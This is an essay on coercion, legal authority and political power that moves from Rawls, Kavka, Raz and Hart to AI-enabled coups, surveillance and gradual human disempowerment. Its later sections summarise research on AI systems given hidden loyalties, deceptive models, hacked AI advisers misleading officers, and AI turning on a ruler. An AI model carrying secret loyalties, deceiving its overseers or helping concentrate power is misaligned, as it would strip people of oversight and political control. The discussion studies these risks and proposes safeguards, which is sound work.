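In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that fair-minded people do their share only when they believe enough others will do theirs, and that normally only enforcement can assure them of this. He disagreed with James Madison, a framer of the American Constitution, who wrote that "if men were angels, no government would be necessary".

The ten households by the river show how much enforcement this requires. When the other nine pay for the levee, a household nets 20 by paying and 27 by not paying. Suppose each household dislikes cheating its neighbours as much as it dislikes losing 10. Not paying is then worth 17, so each household pays if it expects the others to. If it expects nobody else to pay, it still doesn't pay, because paying alone would cost it 7.

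These households need information about what the others will do rather than a fine, and a public list of pledges might be enough. In *State Coercion and Force* (2011), the philosopher Christopher Morris argues that better information increases cooperation where everyone prefers cooperating to cheating, but that coercion may be necessary where many people would rather cheat.

Brennan and Freiman (2022), in *Why not anarchism?*, describe another way to provide assurance without a state. An organiser who needs $100,000 asks people for $100 each. If too few pay, each contributor gets the $100 back plus a $10 bonus. If enough pay, each contributor gets something worth more than $100. A person may still hold back, hoping someone else will make the last payment, but fair-minded people would not want to.

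*Why Even Morally Perfect People Would Need Government* (Kavka 1995) gave a different reason to doubt Madison. Kavka's angels never do anything blameworthy, but their knowledge is limited, and they may reasonably disagree about facts and about which values matter most. Suppose seven angelic households want a levee beside the river, where it would protect the most land, and three want it further back, to spare a burial ground. They can build only one levee, so they need some way to choose.

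In this invented example, the angels could vote, or find a route that spares half the graves. But some may care more about the graves than about reaching an agreement. Each angel rates an outcome by how much of what she thinks is right gets done.

| What she does | Her score if the other side compromises | Her score if the other side refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Compromises | 6 | 0 |
| Refuses | 10 | 2 |

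She does better by refusing, whatever the other side does. But if both refuse, each scores 2, when each would have scored 6 if neither had refused. Kavka assumed that people tend to adopt whatever disposition works, so refusal would spread until disputes went unsettled everywhere. Each angel would still be defending what she believed was right, so none would have become selfish.

A penalty of 5 for refusing would change this. Refusing would then score 5 or −3, and compromising would still score 6 or 0. Kavka thought legal penalties would affect even morally perfect people and also assure each side that the other had to keep to the settlement.

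Kavka also considered angels who shun anyone who breaks the rules, even if the violation did not harm them. If the angels relied on the threat of shunning, they would be coercing one another without a state.

Brennan and Freiman doubt that people who insist on getting their own way are angels. A good person would reconsider what she was doing if she learned that others were setting up a police force to stop her. Brennan and Freiman add that a state would give such people something new to fight over. If the losers of an election would accept the result peacefully, they would also accept a vote held without a state, and if they wouldn't, the state has not settled the dispute.

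That argument leaves out people who would defy an unenforced vote but obey one backed by police. Whether angels need penalties therefore depends on whether a morally perfect person could behave this way, and Kavka's critics have good grounds for denying it. His argument that angels would need common decisions does not depend on whether the critics are right.

The two sides also disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both define a government by its power to coerce. By this definition, angels with a legislature and courts but no police would live in anarchy. Brennan and Freiman accept that angels could have rules and arbitrators. Kavka had already argued that angels who ranked something else above keeping promises would ignore an arbitrator, and that an arbitrator who could force them to obey would amount to a government.

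Some philosophers think even angels who never quarrelled would need enforcement to be free. Philip Pettit holds that one person dominates another if she has a power to interfere in the other's choices that the other does not control. On this view, a neighbour who could wreck my house dominates me even if she is too kind ever to do it, and a state that would stop her seems to set me free. *Domination and enforcement* replies that a state can't give people the kind of control they lack without one, because their control over the powerful would still depend on the powerful being willing to go along. Hume and Hardin similarly observed that rulers depend on what their own guards are willing to do.

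### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought that angels would have law without sanctions. He imagined rational beings who know they have "more than enough reasons to obey the law regardless of sanctions". They would still need someone to make general principles specific and decide doubtful cases.

But if nobody threatens people, it is less clear why they should do what someone else tells them. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks how anyone could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, which he called the service conception, is that authority exists to help people do what they already have reason to do. *The Service Conception* states its main condition, the "normal justification thesis", which is that a person must conform better to the reasons that apply to her anyway by trying to follow the authority's directives than by not trying.

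Suppose an engineer tells the households how high to build each stretch of levee. They already have reason to build it high enough, and she can judge how high that is better than they can. Her directive therefore binds them in Raz's sense, even if she can't punish anyone.

Raz also held that a directive should replace a person's own judgement instead of being one more thing to weigh. Suppose the engineer is right in 90 of 100 choices between two heights. A farmer follows her in 80 of them and overrules her in the 20 where he feels sure she is wrong. If he is right in only 8 of those 20, he gets 86 choices right instead of the 90 he would have got by always obeying her. He gets the full benefit of her expertise only if he stops checking her answers against his own.

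The same reasoning limits her authority. A household that includes a better engineer has no reason to obey her about the levee, and no household has reason to obey her about growing barley. Raz also excluded matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly, and choosing a husband or wife is probably one of them. He therefore denied that people have a general obligation to obey the law. A law may bind one person and not another, although states usually claim authority over everyone.

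In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, Darwall (2011) objects that better results are the wrong kind of reason for authority. If following an investor's instructions would make me richer, I would be foolish to ignore her, but she has no right to give me orders and I do not wrong her by refusing. Raz's condition seems better at explaining why it can be wise to follow someone than why that person may demand obedience.

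### Whether coordination creates a duty to obey

The legal philosopher John Finnis argued that law has moral authority because it lets people coordinate for the common good. In *Law, Co-ordination, and the Common Good*, Green (1983) doubted that coordination alone could create a duty to obey.

For example, if parliament repealed the rule of the road tonight, drivers would still keep to the right in the morning, without any duty to the government to do so. The expectation that others will do the same would coordinate them, which is the role Finnis assigned to authority.

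The levee is a harder case, because a household gains by not paying. If its neighbours pay, fairness may require it to pay its share too. But it would owe that duty to its neighbours, and only for the levee, so it would not have to obey every other law the official makes. A driver who stops at a red light on an empty road is coordinating with nobody, but the law still requires him to stop.

Finnis replied that his critics had used the narrow idea of coordination found in game theory. He meant that law helps people pursue many different projects without getting in one another's way, and that it can do this only if people do not choose which laws to obey. This makes a better case for obeying a reasonably just legal system as a whole, but its strength depends on how much harm a particular act of disobedience would do.

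### Whether law coerces the people who obey it

Edmundson (1995), in *Is Law Coercive?*, noticed that the word "coercive" gives critics of the state an advantage. People presume that coercion is wrong until someone justifies it, so calling the law coercive shifts the burden of justification to its defenders. He concluded that law is not coercive except in extraordinary circumstances.

He drew on recent analyses of coercion, including one by the philosopher Alan Wertheimer. On Wertheimer's account, a threat coerces someone only if it is wrong to make and leaves her no reasonable alternative. A robber who threatens to shoot coerces his victim, but a lender who threatens to sue over an unpaid debt does not coerce the borrower, because the lender is entitled to sue. If the state is likewise entitled to jail thieves, it does not coerce people by threatening to jail them for theft.

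The state still has to justify itself under this definition, because we would have to know that it is entitled to punish theft before we could say that its threat is not coercive. Parsons ran into a similar difficulty when he excluded bare threats from power. It is simpler to say that the law coerces the thief and is right to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the state's enforcement of law as one of the clearest and most important uses of coercion.

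The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a better argument for Edmundson's side in *The Concept of Law* (1961), where he rejected the nineteenth-century theory that laws are commands backed by threats. Many laws give people powers instead of duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* gives the example of the rule that a will must be signed. Under this rule an unsigned document doesn't count as a will, but nobody is ordered to make a will or punished for forgetting to sign one.

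After Hart, most legal philosophers agreed that coercion was not essential to law, and many stopped paying much attention to it. The American legal scholar Frederick Schauer thought this was a mistake. In *The Force of Law* (2015), he accepted that law without coercion is possible in theory, but pointed out that legal systems everywhere use it. He objected to studying only the features that law must have in every imaginable world, since flight is important to the study of birds even though penguins can't fly.

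*Coercion and the Law*, in the New Rambler Review, quotes Schauer as writing, "Law makes us do things we do not want to do." He warned against assuming that everyone who acts as the law requires is obeying it. Most people would not commit murder even if it were legal, so their good behaviour is no evidence of whether they would follow a law they disliked. Dahl's man on the street corner, who orders drivers to keep to the side they already use, made the same mistake when he credited their driving to his own power.

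*How to Explain Things with Force*, a review of Schauer's book, objects that law can also change what people morally ought to do. A driver who keeps right to avoid killing anyone is responding to a situation the law created, even if she never thinks about the fine. Green (2016), in *The forces of law*, likewise argues that law has force in three ways: it imposes duties, uses coercion, and exercises social power. So even though Schauer found sanctions nearly everywhere, people may often obey for other reasons.

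### If coercion is universal but not essential

Philosophers have since looked for positions between Hart's and the older theory. *The Nature of Law and Potential Coercion* (2020) argues that law is by nature "coercion-apt", meaning well suited to coercive enforcement, although a legal system need not authorise any. In *On Coercion and the (Functions of) Law*, Rabanos (2024) writes that the consensus was first that coercion was essential to law and then that it was not, and that this later consensus has recently come under attack.

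*Angels, Demons, Us* (2026) argues that Madison was wrong and Raz was right. It traces the argument to the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, who asked how people would have lived together if they had never sinned. Although Aquinas and Raz disagreed about what law is, both thought virtuous beings would need law to coordinate. When Anna Lukina presented this argument at a seminar in March 2026, MCC, the Hungarian college that hosted her, reported a debate over whether binding rules are coercive even without sanctions. If coercion means a threat to make someone worse off, such rules are not coercive, though the three households who wanted to spare the burial ground would still have to live with the levee.

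Their position suggests that Rawls tied justification too closely to coercion. Boettcher, in *Coercion and the Subject Matter of Public Justification*, argues that citizens must justify to one another their political decision-making about society's basic institutions, partly because those institutions are coercive. Ending the penalties would remove one objection to the levee decision, but the seven households would still owe the other three an explanation.

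Rawls's demand applies to every existing state if they all use coercion in practice, however political power is defined. If coercion is not part of that definition, a government can't defend a particular penalty by saying that all government is coercive. It has to show that it could not get the same result with information, a fair procedure or a smaller threat. Morris argues that legitimate states should need much less force than others. But a state that uses little force is not necessarily legitimate, because a terrifying state may seldom have to carry out its threats.

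The Netherlands required its citizens to vote until 1970, and fined some of those who did not. Turnout in parliamentary elections fell from about 95 percent in 1967 to 79 percent in 1971, so most of the electorate still voted without a legal duty or the risk of a fine. Because the country dropped both together, the fall does not show whether the duty or the fine had brought the missing voters to the polls.

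## AI and rulers who need fewer soldiers and officials

The Dutch government needed officials to collect fines from people who didn't vote, whether or not the fines kept turnout up, and officials sometimes refuse orders. In October 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy. The next official in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order. The two refusals still helped turn the public against Nixon, and within two weeks his administration had to appoint another prosecutor.

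Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, cite this episode as an example of a check that AI could remove. They argue that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power over a country, including an established democracy. They include cases where an elected leader gradually removes the limits on his power until he can dismiss the legislature.

Their argument, published in April 2025, is about AI far more capable than the systems of that time. They assume it outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and can control robots able to replace soldiers. They do not estimate how many leaders would want to use it this way.

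### How a small group might seize power

A government might replace soldiers or civil servants with AI systems that put one leader's orders first. Davidson and colleagues think this could happen without anyone planning a coup. A head of state who formally commands the army has a legitimate reason to want its robots to obey him. The designers might train the robots to follow both the law and the commander without settling which comes first, especially if a war is coming and the army is in a hurry. Designers who tried to settle it would face hard questions, such as what a robot should do when a president and a court disagree about what is legal. A leader could also give the robots false information, or justify an order with a legal loophole that no human soldier would take seriously.

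AI systems might also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else. Davidson and colleagues think the head of an AI company is the person most likely to arrange this. If the company had replaced its researchers with AI, he could tell those systems to build the loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to later ones. Some of these could eventually run an army's weapons. Researchers had trained models to hide their aims, but in 2025 this deception was basic and easy to discover. Secretly giving a leading model a flexible loyalty to one person would have been very difficult, because it would have taken a lot of work by people who might reveal the plan.

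A few people could also gain exclusive access to AI much stronger than anyone else's. They might use it to hack into military robots or to design and build weapons in secret. Even an army of human soldiers could be vulnerable. In one scenario, its officers all rely on the same AI adviser, and plotters hack the adviser to tell every officer that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. The plotters Singh describes used radio stations for the same purpose. Each officer receives the advice privately, but if he knows the others use the same system, he may guess that they have received it too.

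*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the same argument about rulers who are already in power. Today's dictators need a coalition of supporters to run the state and put down uprisings, and those supporters can abandon them. A dictator with a loyal automated army, police force and bureaucracy would no longer need those supporters.

### The enforcement example with machines

On the coercion view, whoever controls enforcement holds political power. This was only partly true in the earlier example, in which 1,000 citizens could each gain 10 by disobeying and the police could punish 50 people with a penalty of 100 each. Disobeying was worthwhile if more than 500 people did it, so the ruler's survival depended on how many others each citizen expected to disobey.

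Suppose 50 officers carried out the 50 punishments, one each, and machines now let each officer punish three people, so the police can punish 150. If all 1,000 citizens disobey, each gains 10 but has a 15 percent chance of a penalty of 100, which is an average loss of 15. Each citizen therefore does better by obeying, whatever the others do. Once the police can punish more than 100 people, a rumour or a crowded square that suggests others will disobey no longer gives anyone a reason to join in.

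The ruler still depends on what his officers do. If 17 of the 50 refuse to work, the other 33 can punish only 99 people, and people can again benefit from disobeying en masse. The table shows how this changes when each officer can punish more people.

| People each officer can punish | People 50 officers can punish | When disobeying pays | Officers who must refuse before mass disobedience can pay |
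|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | When more than 500 disobey | None |
| 3 | 150 | Never | 17 |
| 10 | 500 | Never | 41 |
| 101 | All 1,000 citizens | Never | All 50 |

On the cooperation view, rulers are held in check by their need for willing soldiers and officials, and the last column measures that check. Citizens' expectations stop mattering after a modest amount of automation, but officers' expectations matter for much longer. If 17 officers must refuse for the refusal to succeed, an officer who thinks that 16 others will refuse has a reason to join them. He has less reason if it takes 41, and in the last row a single loyal officer can keep everyone obedient. A ruler who can operate the machines himself doesn't need even that officer, which is the case Arendt described as one man with a push button.

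These numbers depend on how much people want to disobey. If the ruler treats them so badly that each would gain 30 by disobeying, he must be able to punish more than 300 of them. Some people will also resist even if they are certain to be punished. Automation therefore lets a ruler mistreat people more before he risks a revolt, but severe enough mistreatment can still provoke one.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

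Police can punish someone only if they know who he is, and facial recognition helps them find out. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether local governments in China buy the technology in response to unrest and whether it works. They took 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from a database of events reported in the news. They searched almost 3 million government contracts for purchases from 7,837 facial-recognition companies, and found 28,023 by police and other security agencies. One contract, with a police department in Heilongjiang Province, required a system that covered at least 30 million people.

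Prefectures, which are large administrative districts, bought more facial recognition for their police in the quarter after an outbreak of unrest. An increase in unrest of one standard deviation, a common measure of how much numbers vary, went with an increase in purchases of about 0.2 standard deviations. By that estimate, a large outbreak of about 18 extra incidents would lead to roughly 0.7 extra contracts. In a typical quarter, a prefecture had 2.4 incidents and its security agencies signed 1.7 contracts. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, which suggests that officials were mostly reacting to it.

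Fast-growing cities might have more unrest and also buy more technology. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people gather, to isolate unrest that had little to do with a city's economy. They predicted unrest by combining local conditions such as rain and thunder with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day. This predicted unrest was also followed by more purchases, and the estimated effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

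They used the weather again to test whether the technology worked. Weather that usually encourages unrest led to less unrest in prefectures whose police had already bought more facial recognition. Systems bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference. This is fairly good evidence that the police systems reduced unrest, though the police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest, and the cameras alone may deter people.

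Police forces that bought more of the technology later hired fewer officers, and a larger share of those they hired were skilled desk workers. This resembles the example, where fewer officers could each reach more people. But the remaining officers still had to make the arrests. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI. In November 2022, after years of such purchases, people in several Chinese cities protested against covid restrictions. The police later tracked down many of the protesters, but the government lifted most of the restrictions within weeks, partly because the virus was already spreading out of control.

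### Surveillance and targeting in six countries

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems. Four come from countries that Freedom House rates as free (the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Israel), and two from countries it rates as not free (China and Russia). The paper traces each system from conception to current use, drawing on audits, official documents, leaks and investigative reporting, to find features that help a government coerce people or avoid accountability.

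| System | What it does | What Sania and colleagues report |
|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras, United States | Read number plates | Police must record why they search the data, but often do so too vaguely for an audit to work |
| Facial-recognition vans, United Kingdom | Help police identify suspects in public | Thirteen police forces use them, and operators have wide discretion |
| SlimmeCheck, Netherlands | Flagged possible welfare fraud in Amsterdam | It wrongly flagged foreigners more often, and the city scrapped it after audits |
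| Lavender, Israel | Recommended military targets in Gaza | Analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds on a target, checking only that he was male |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform, China | Combines data on people in Xinjiang, especially Uyghurs | Simple rules, rather than AI predictions, determined whom to detain |
| Sfera, Russia | Takes payments on the Moscow metro by recognising faces | By 2022, it had helped police detain 141 residents over protests |

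Lavender is the most important case for the cooperation view. The Israeli military says its analysts verify that each target meets the criteria of international law and its own directives. But if the reports are right, people remained in the process and hardly exercised any judgement. The need for willing officials limits a ruler only if those officials check what they approve, so a machine that names targets faster than people can check them may weaken that limit without replacing anyone.

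The six systems identify people, and human officials then stop them, arrest them or approve an attack. None of the systems could carry out a coup. Sania and colleagues conclude that AI can already help governments rule in authoritarian ways without being especially capable. In Moscow, for example, officials introduced the system as a convenience for passengers, and police then used it to arrest past protesters before public holidays.

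They also conclude that a country's type of government does not fully explain whether its systems have dangerous features. That is true of their six cases, but they looked only for features that enable abuse and left those that prevent it for later research. Their material suggests that the type of government matters. Outside evaluators tested the Dutch and British systems, and the only one that officials formally scrapped was in Amsterdam. But the sample is only six systems, chosen partly because information about them was available in English, so it can't show how common either outcome is.

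### People and rivals a usurper would still face

Even an automated army needs electricity, spare parts, software updates and people to repair it. Suppose each officer in the example can punish ten people, but five technicians maintain all the machines. Either 41 officers or all five technicians could stop the police by refusing to cooperate, so automation may give a few specialists more power than the officers had. But a ruler can watch, pay or replace five people more easily than 50. Suppliers may also be glad to help. In China, facial-recognition firms produced about 49 percent more software within two years of their first police contract in a place with high unrest, and much of it was for commercial customers.

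Davidson and colleagues would reply that AI could eventually do the technicians' and suppliers' work too, and replace the usurper's closest allies once he has won. They accept that this would take time. Their argument is therefore weaker for a partly automated country, where foreign chipmakers, power workers and many human soldiers could still refuse to help.

They point out that plotters do not need to control a whole army. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967, and ten carried out a successful coup in Ghana in 1981. But such small groups won because thousands of other soldiers did not stop them. If a usurper controlled only a few automated units, the remaining soldiers would still have to decide which side to back, as in any other coup.

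Davidson and colleagues concede that a small group would still find it hard to take over a country if everyone had access to the same AI capabilities. They expect access to narrow because leading models are becoming more expensive to build, governments may merge projects for security, and companies may keep their most dangerous systems to themselves. They also cite Davidson's estimate of a 40 percent chance that better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. A company with a lead of a few months could then have far more capable AI than its rivals.

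Some of their evidence counts against their prediction of a large lead. Only four groups trained the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, but more than twenty have done so since. The computing power needed to match a given model was falling by about two thirds a year, which helps rivals catch up. Their prediction therefore depends heavily on how fast AI can improve itself. Control by a single leader within a country is a different problem, because a president might deny the legislature and courts access to AI even if ten companies sold equally good models.

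A successful coup also need not lead to permanent rule. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that concentrated power does not by itself establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts it must explain why people's ways of correcting the situation would fail. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* offers part of an explanation, which is that human supporters change their minds, whereas a ruler could copy an AI system with its loyalty unchanged. This would protect the ruler from betrayal by his own side but not from foreign states. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders could prevent permanent rule in a single country, unless they had agreed by treaty not to interfere.

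A would-be ruler might also wrongly believe that his AI systems share his aims. They could then help him take power and later take it from him.

### Where the coercion and cooperation views fail

Automation makes the coercion view's main prediction more accurate, because a ruler with machines that obey him needs less support from other people. But the view does not explain how he gets control of the machines. He can't use a robot army to force engineers to design it, officials to buy it, or judges and legislators to let him command it. Until the robots are in place, he depends on other people as much as earlier rulers did.

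It also becomes harder to tell who has control. In one scenario in *AI-Enabled Coups*, the American president commands an army whose robots are secretly loyal to the head of a government AI project. The president would appear to control enforcement until the robots surrounded the White House. An unusual order would at least show whom human soldiers obeyed, but a machine can follow the president's orders for years and still be designed to obey someone else later.

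The cooperation view fails for a different reason, which is that it doesn't explain why enforcement must always take many people. Hume wrote that even a despot must lead his soldiers by their opinion, and Sharp wrote that all rulers depend on people's cooperation, but both were describing enforcement that did take many people. People ruled by robots could not end that rule by withdrawing their support, even if it counts only as violence and not as power in Arendt's sense.

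The cooperation view is more useful for the period before a coup because it focuses on the people whose help a would-be ruler still needs. In an automating state, many of them are programmers and procurement officials rather than soldiers. They would have to refuse years before the coup, when the order might be a routine change to a contract. Nixon's attorney general knew what he was being asked to do, but an engineer who decides how a robot should rank conflicting instructions may not realize that she is deciding the outcome of a future coup.

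### Safeguards

Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards to keep power dependent on the agreement of several people. Developers should train AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone build hidden loyalties into AI. No single official should be able to command enough military AI to carry out a coup, so some orders would need approval from several senior people. Armies should buy systems from more than one developer so that a hidden loyalty in one company's products would not affect every weapon.

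Independent auditors would then check whether the systems follow these rules. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. Teams that could inspect the training data succeeded, but a team that could only question the model did not. They therefore want auditors to see the data and code as well as the finished system. They would also divide development among separate teams and store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places so that people could detect tampering. These precautions have to work even against a company's chief executive, who may have the authority to demand exceptions.

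They also want to share strong capabilities widely enough that nobody has them alone. They think the public should usually have AI that gives strategic advice, which is the easiest kind to share. Hacking tools are more dangerous, so defenders of important systems should get them first, while several others monitor how the defenders use them. A single national AI project could make models easier to protect from foreign spies and reduce the pressure to race. But it would leave no outside group skilled enough to check its work, so they would avoid one unless other dangers made it necessary.

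A leader trying to seize power could remove many of these safeguards. Davidson and colleagues think they would still help, because some people seize power only when they have an easy opportunity, and because other powerful people would resist losing their share of control. But that resistance could fail as it does in Weingast's game. A president who wants sole command of the army's AI may offer the companies profitable contracts and his party more seats, just as the ruler bought off the merchants while he robbed the farmers. Clear rules would help the others agree on when he had gone too far, but this would matter only while he still needed something from them. For this reason, *AI-Enabled Coups* also recommends that AI companies let employees keep some influence over development after machines can do their jobs.

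## What happens to citizens' influence when the state needs them less

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that if economies and governments came to need people less, people would slowly lose influence over them, even if no AI system rebelled and nobody set out to seize power. Similarly, a company has less choice about giving its employees influence while it would fail without them. If machines could do their jobs, the company might let them keep some influence at first but later take it away.

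The argument starts from the claim that large institutions serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. People influence these institutions deliberately by voting, choosing what to buy and going on strike. They also influence them without trying, because an institution that depends on people's labor has to keep them fed, trained and reasonably willing to work. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

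In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of national output, and about 60 percent of output goes to workers as pay. Companies make what ordinary people want because those people have wages to spend. If AI did most of the work, most of those wages would stop. Culture depends on people too. Ideologies that ruined their followers have usually died out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology even if it had few human followers left.

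Companies that earned more from AI could spend more on lobbying against laws to protect jobs, as tobacco companies lobbied against tobacco regulation for decades. That could make it harder for people to use one institution to correct another.

### Taxes, labour, officials and soldiers

Kulveit and colleagues apply Tilly's idea that European rulers made concessions because they needed their subjects' money and service. Taxes are the simplest case. Suppose a school costs 10 and raises its pupils' later earnings by 50. A government that taxes earnings at 30 percent collects 15, so it gains 5 by building the school. If AI can do most of what the pupils would have learned to do, the school might raise their earnings by only 20. The government would then collect 6 and lose 4. This example applies Olson's reasoning about roads to a ruler whose subjects have become less productive than his machines.

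Governments have also needed educated workers to compete with other countries. Kulveit and colleagues say this need helped turn South Korea and Taiwan from dictatorships into democracies after about two generations. But the political scientist Agustina Paglayan found that governments in Europe and Latin America often expanded primary schooling after civil wars for a different reason, to teach children to obey. A government that could keep order with machines might lose that reason to educate people as well.

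Officials are a third tie between the state and its citizens. They interpret rules and can question or refuse orders. AI systems would apply the rules more consistently, take no bribes and build no personal followings, so an honest government would have good reasons to prefer them. If AI systems also drafted and interpreted the laws, citizens might need AI to find out what the law required of them, and politicians to find out what they were voting for.

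Military service has given people influence because governments that needed large, motivated armies extended political rights to the men they drafted. A government also can't treat people too badly if its soldiers come from their families. An automated army weakens both constraints, whether or not anyone intends to seize power. A government might automate its army only because its rivals were automating theirs, and it might replace its officials and analysts for the same reason.

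The process could therefore happen under leaders who respect democracy. Elections would continue, but striking or withholding taxes would no longer have much effect, so people would have little except their votes to defend their rights.

Kulveit and colleagues object that the obvious remedy, taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, would make citizens depend on the government just as it stopped depending on them. The government would then have leverage over the people who are supposed to control it.

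### States that live on oil

Some governments already need little from their citizens. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares a future AI economy to a rentier state, which lives mainly on income from a natural resource, usually oil, rather than on taxes. Such countries often do worse than others at raising living standards, a pattern social scientists call the "resource curse". Their governments can get by with investing just enough to get the oil to the ports. AI companies, and the states that tax them, would face a similar temptation to invest only in what produces their income. The temptation might be stronger with AI, which, unlike oil, does not run out and could also run the government ministries.

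According to *The Intelligence Curse*, taxes on companies of every kind supplied 11.5 percent of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2022. Oil supplies about 30 percent of revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. If the share from company taxes rose towards those levels, Drago and Laine would take it as evidence that the curse had begun.

Oil income leaves people poor in some autocracies but not in others. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received slightly more than $8,000 a year per person in resource income between 1995 and 2014, and each had an autocrat who had taken power in the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences to the threats rulers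 faced, and argue that Oman's government built a welfare state because it feared revolt. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes them but doubts that fear of revolt would protect people from a state that could use AI to find rebels and drones to defeat them.

Norway did better still, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. But it was a stable democracy with honest officials long before it found oil. A reader commenting on the online series *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway differs from Congo, the essays' example of failure, in too many ways for the comparison to prove anything about institutions. Political scientists have tried to avoid this problem by studying many countries over time.

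### The evidence on oil and democracy

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997 and found that states that relied more on oil exports were less democratic. This was true even outside the Middle East and after controlling for other differences. Other minerals had a similar effect, but other commodities did not. Ross considered three explanations. Oil money may let a government keep taxes low and buy support, it may pay for stronger security forces, and it may make a country richer without the social changes that usually lead people to demand democracy.

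Ross also quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who found little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had ever led people to demand a say in how rulers spent the money. Heavy taxes caused revolts, especially in the countryside, but these did not turn into pressure for democracy. If Waterbury is right, a government's need for taxes gives its citizens less influence than the argument about AI assumes.

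A more general objection is that oil states may have been undemocratic for older reasons, such as their colonial history. Haber and Menaldo therefore compared each country with itself over time in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), using data going back to 1800. They studied 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals. As resource income grew, democracy tended to decline in eight of them and increase in 19, with no clear pattern in the other 26. They concluded that growing reliance on resources does not make countries more authoritarian, and may even do the opposite.

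Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and raised two objections. The first was that the 53 countries needed a comparison group. Oil countries did become more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil democratised further and faster, so oil may still have held back democracy in the countries that had it.

They also objected that oil mattered little for most of the two centuries. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Foreign companies kept most of the profit until the 1970s, when governments seized the oil fields or forced better terms on the companies. By one estimate, governments' share of the profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. Countries with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate between 1940 and 1980, but after 1980 those without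 oil did so more than twice as often.

The size of the effect is less certain. Andersen and Ross estimated that an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years if the change came in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it came in 1984. They thought these estimates were too low for dictatorships, because other studies found that oil keeps dictatorships in place but has no average effect on democracies.

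Researchers still disagree about whether oil income hinders democracy. In *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent found that it had no robust long-run effect on three measures of democracy. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner argue that oil's harm to democracy is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that the small Gulf states distort the results because only the ones that survived appear in the data. Since the early 1980s, Latin America's oil producers have become democratic while the Middle East's have stayed autocratic. Smith and Waldner think oil may have helped new democracies last in some regions.

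This only partly supports the comparison with AI. Oil money probably helped some dictators survive after 1980, but the evidence that it destroys established democracies, whose citizens have the most influence to lose, is weak. Oil money also seems to have mattered most once governments controlled it. A country that bought its AI from foreign companies might lose its taxes on wages and gain little in return, leaving its government poorer and no more independent of its citizens. But even the richest oil states have needed people to staff their ministries and guard their palaces, so their history can't show what happens when machines do that work too.

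### A richer society with weaker citizens

A society's power and its members' influence could move in opposite directions. In a hypothetical economy that illustrates this, the government taxes all income at 30 percent.

| | Total output | Workers' income | Tax revenue | Tax revenue from workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 60 | 30 | 18 |
| Partly automated | 400 | 80 | 120 | 24 |
| Almost fully automated | 1,000 | 40 | 300 | 12 |

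Workers are better off in the second row than in the first, although their share of output has fallen from 60 to 20 percent. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, and use "absolute disempowerment" for cases where people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy, perhaps because AI companies have bid up the price of land and energy. In a simple model they adapt from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so early wage growth would be poor evidence that the danger had passed.

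If every worker in the example refused to pay tax, the government would lose 60 percent of its revenue in the first row and 4 percent in the last. In the last row, the government could easily afford to help, since 20 of its 300 would bring workers' income back to 60, but it would lose less by refusing to help than it would have in the first row.

Under Parsons's theory, this would count as growth, since a government with ten times the revenue can mobilise far more resources for public goals. As Read complained, the theory gives no way to work out how much of that growth reaches a particular household. Parsons's 1963 definition, which is about getting people to meet their obligations, doesn't fit well either, because a government that can have robots build a levee doesn't need to oblige anyone to build it.

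An observer who holds the coercion view would look for whoever gained control, and might find nobody. Managers replace clerks to cut costs, legislators pay for automated offices because voters want quicker service, and generals buy what their rivals have bought. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents. Weber's definition of power requires someone to carry out their will, but this outcome need not be what anyone wanted.

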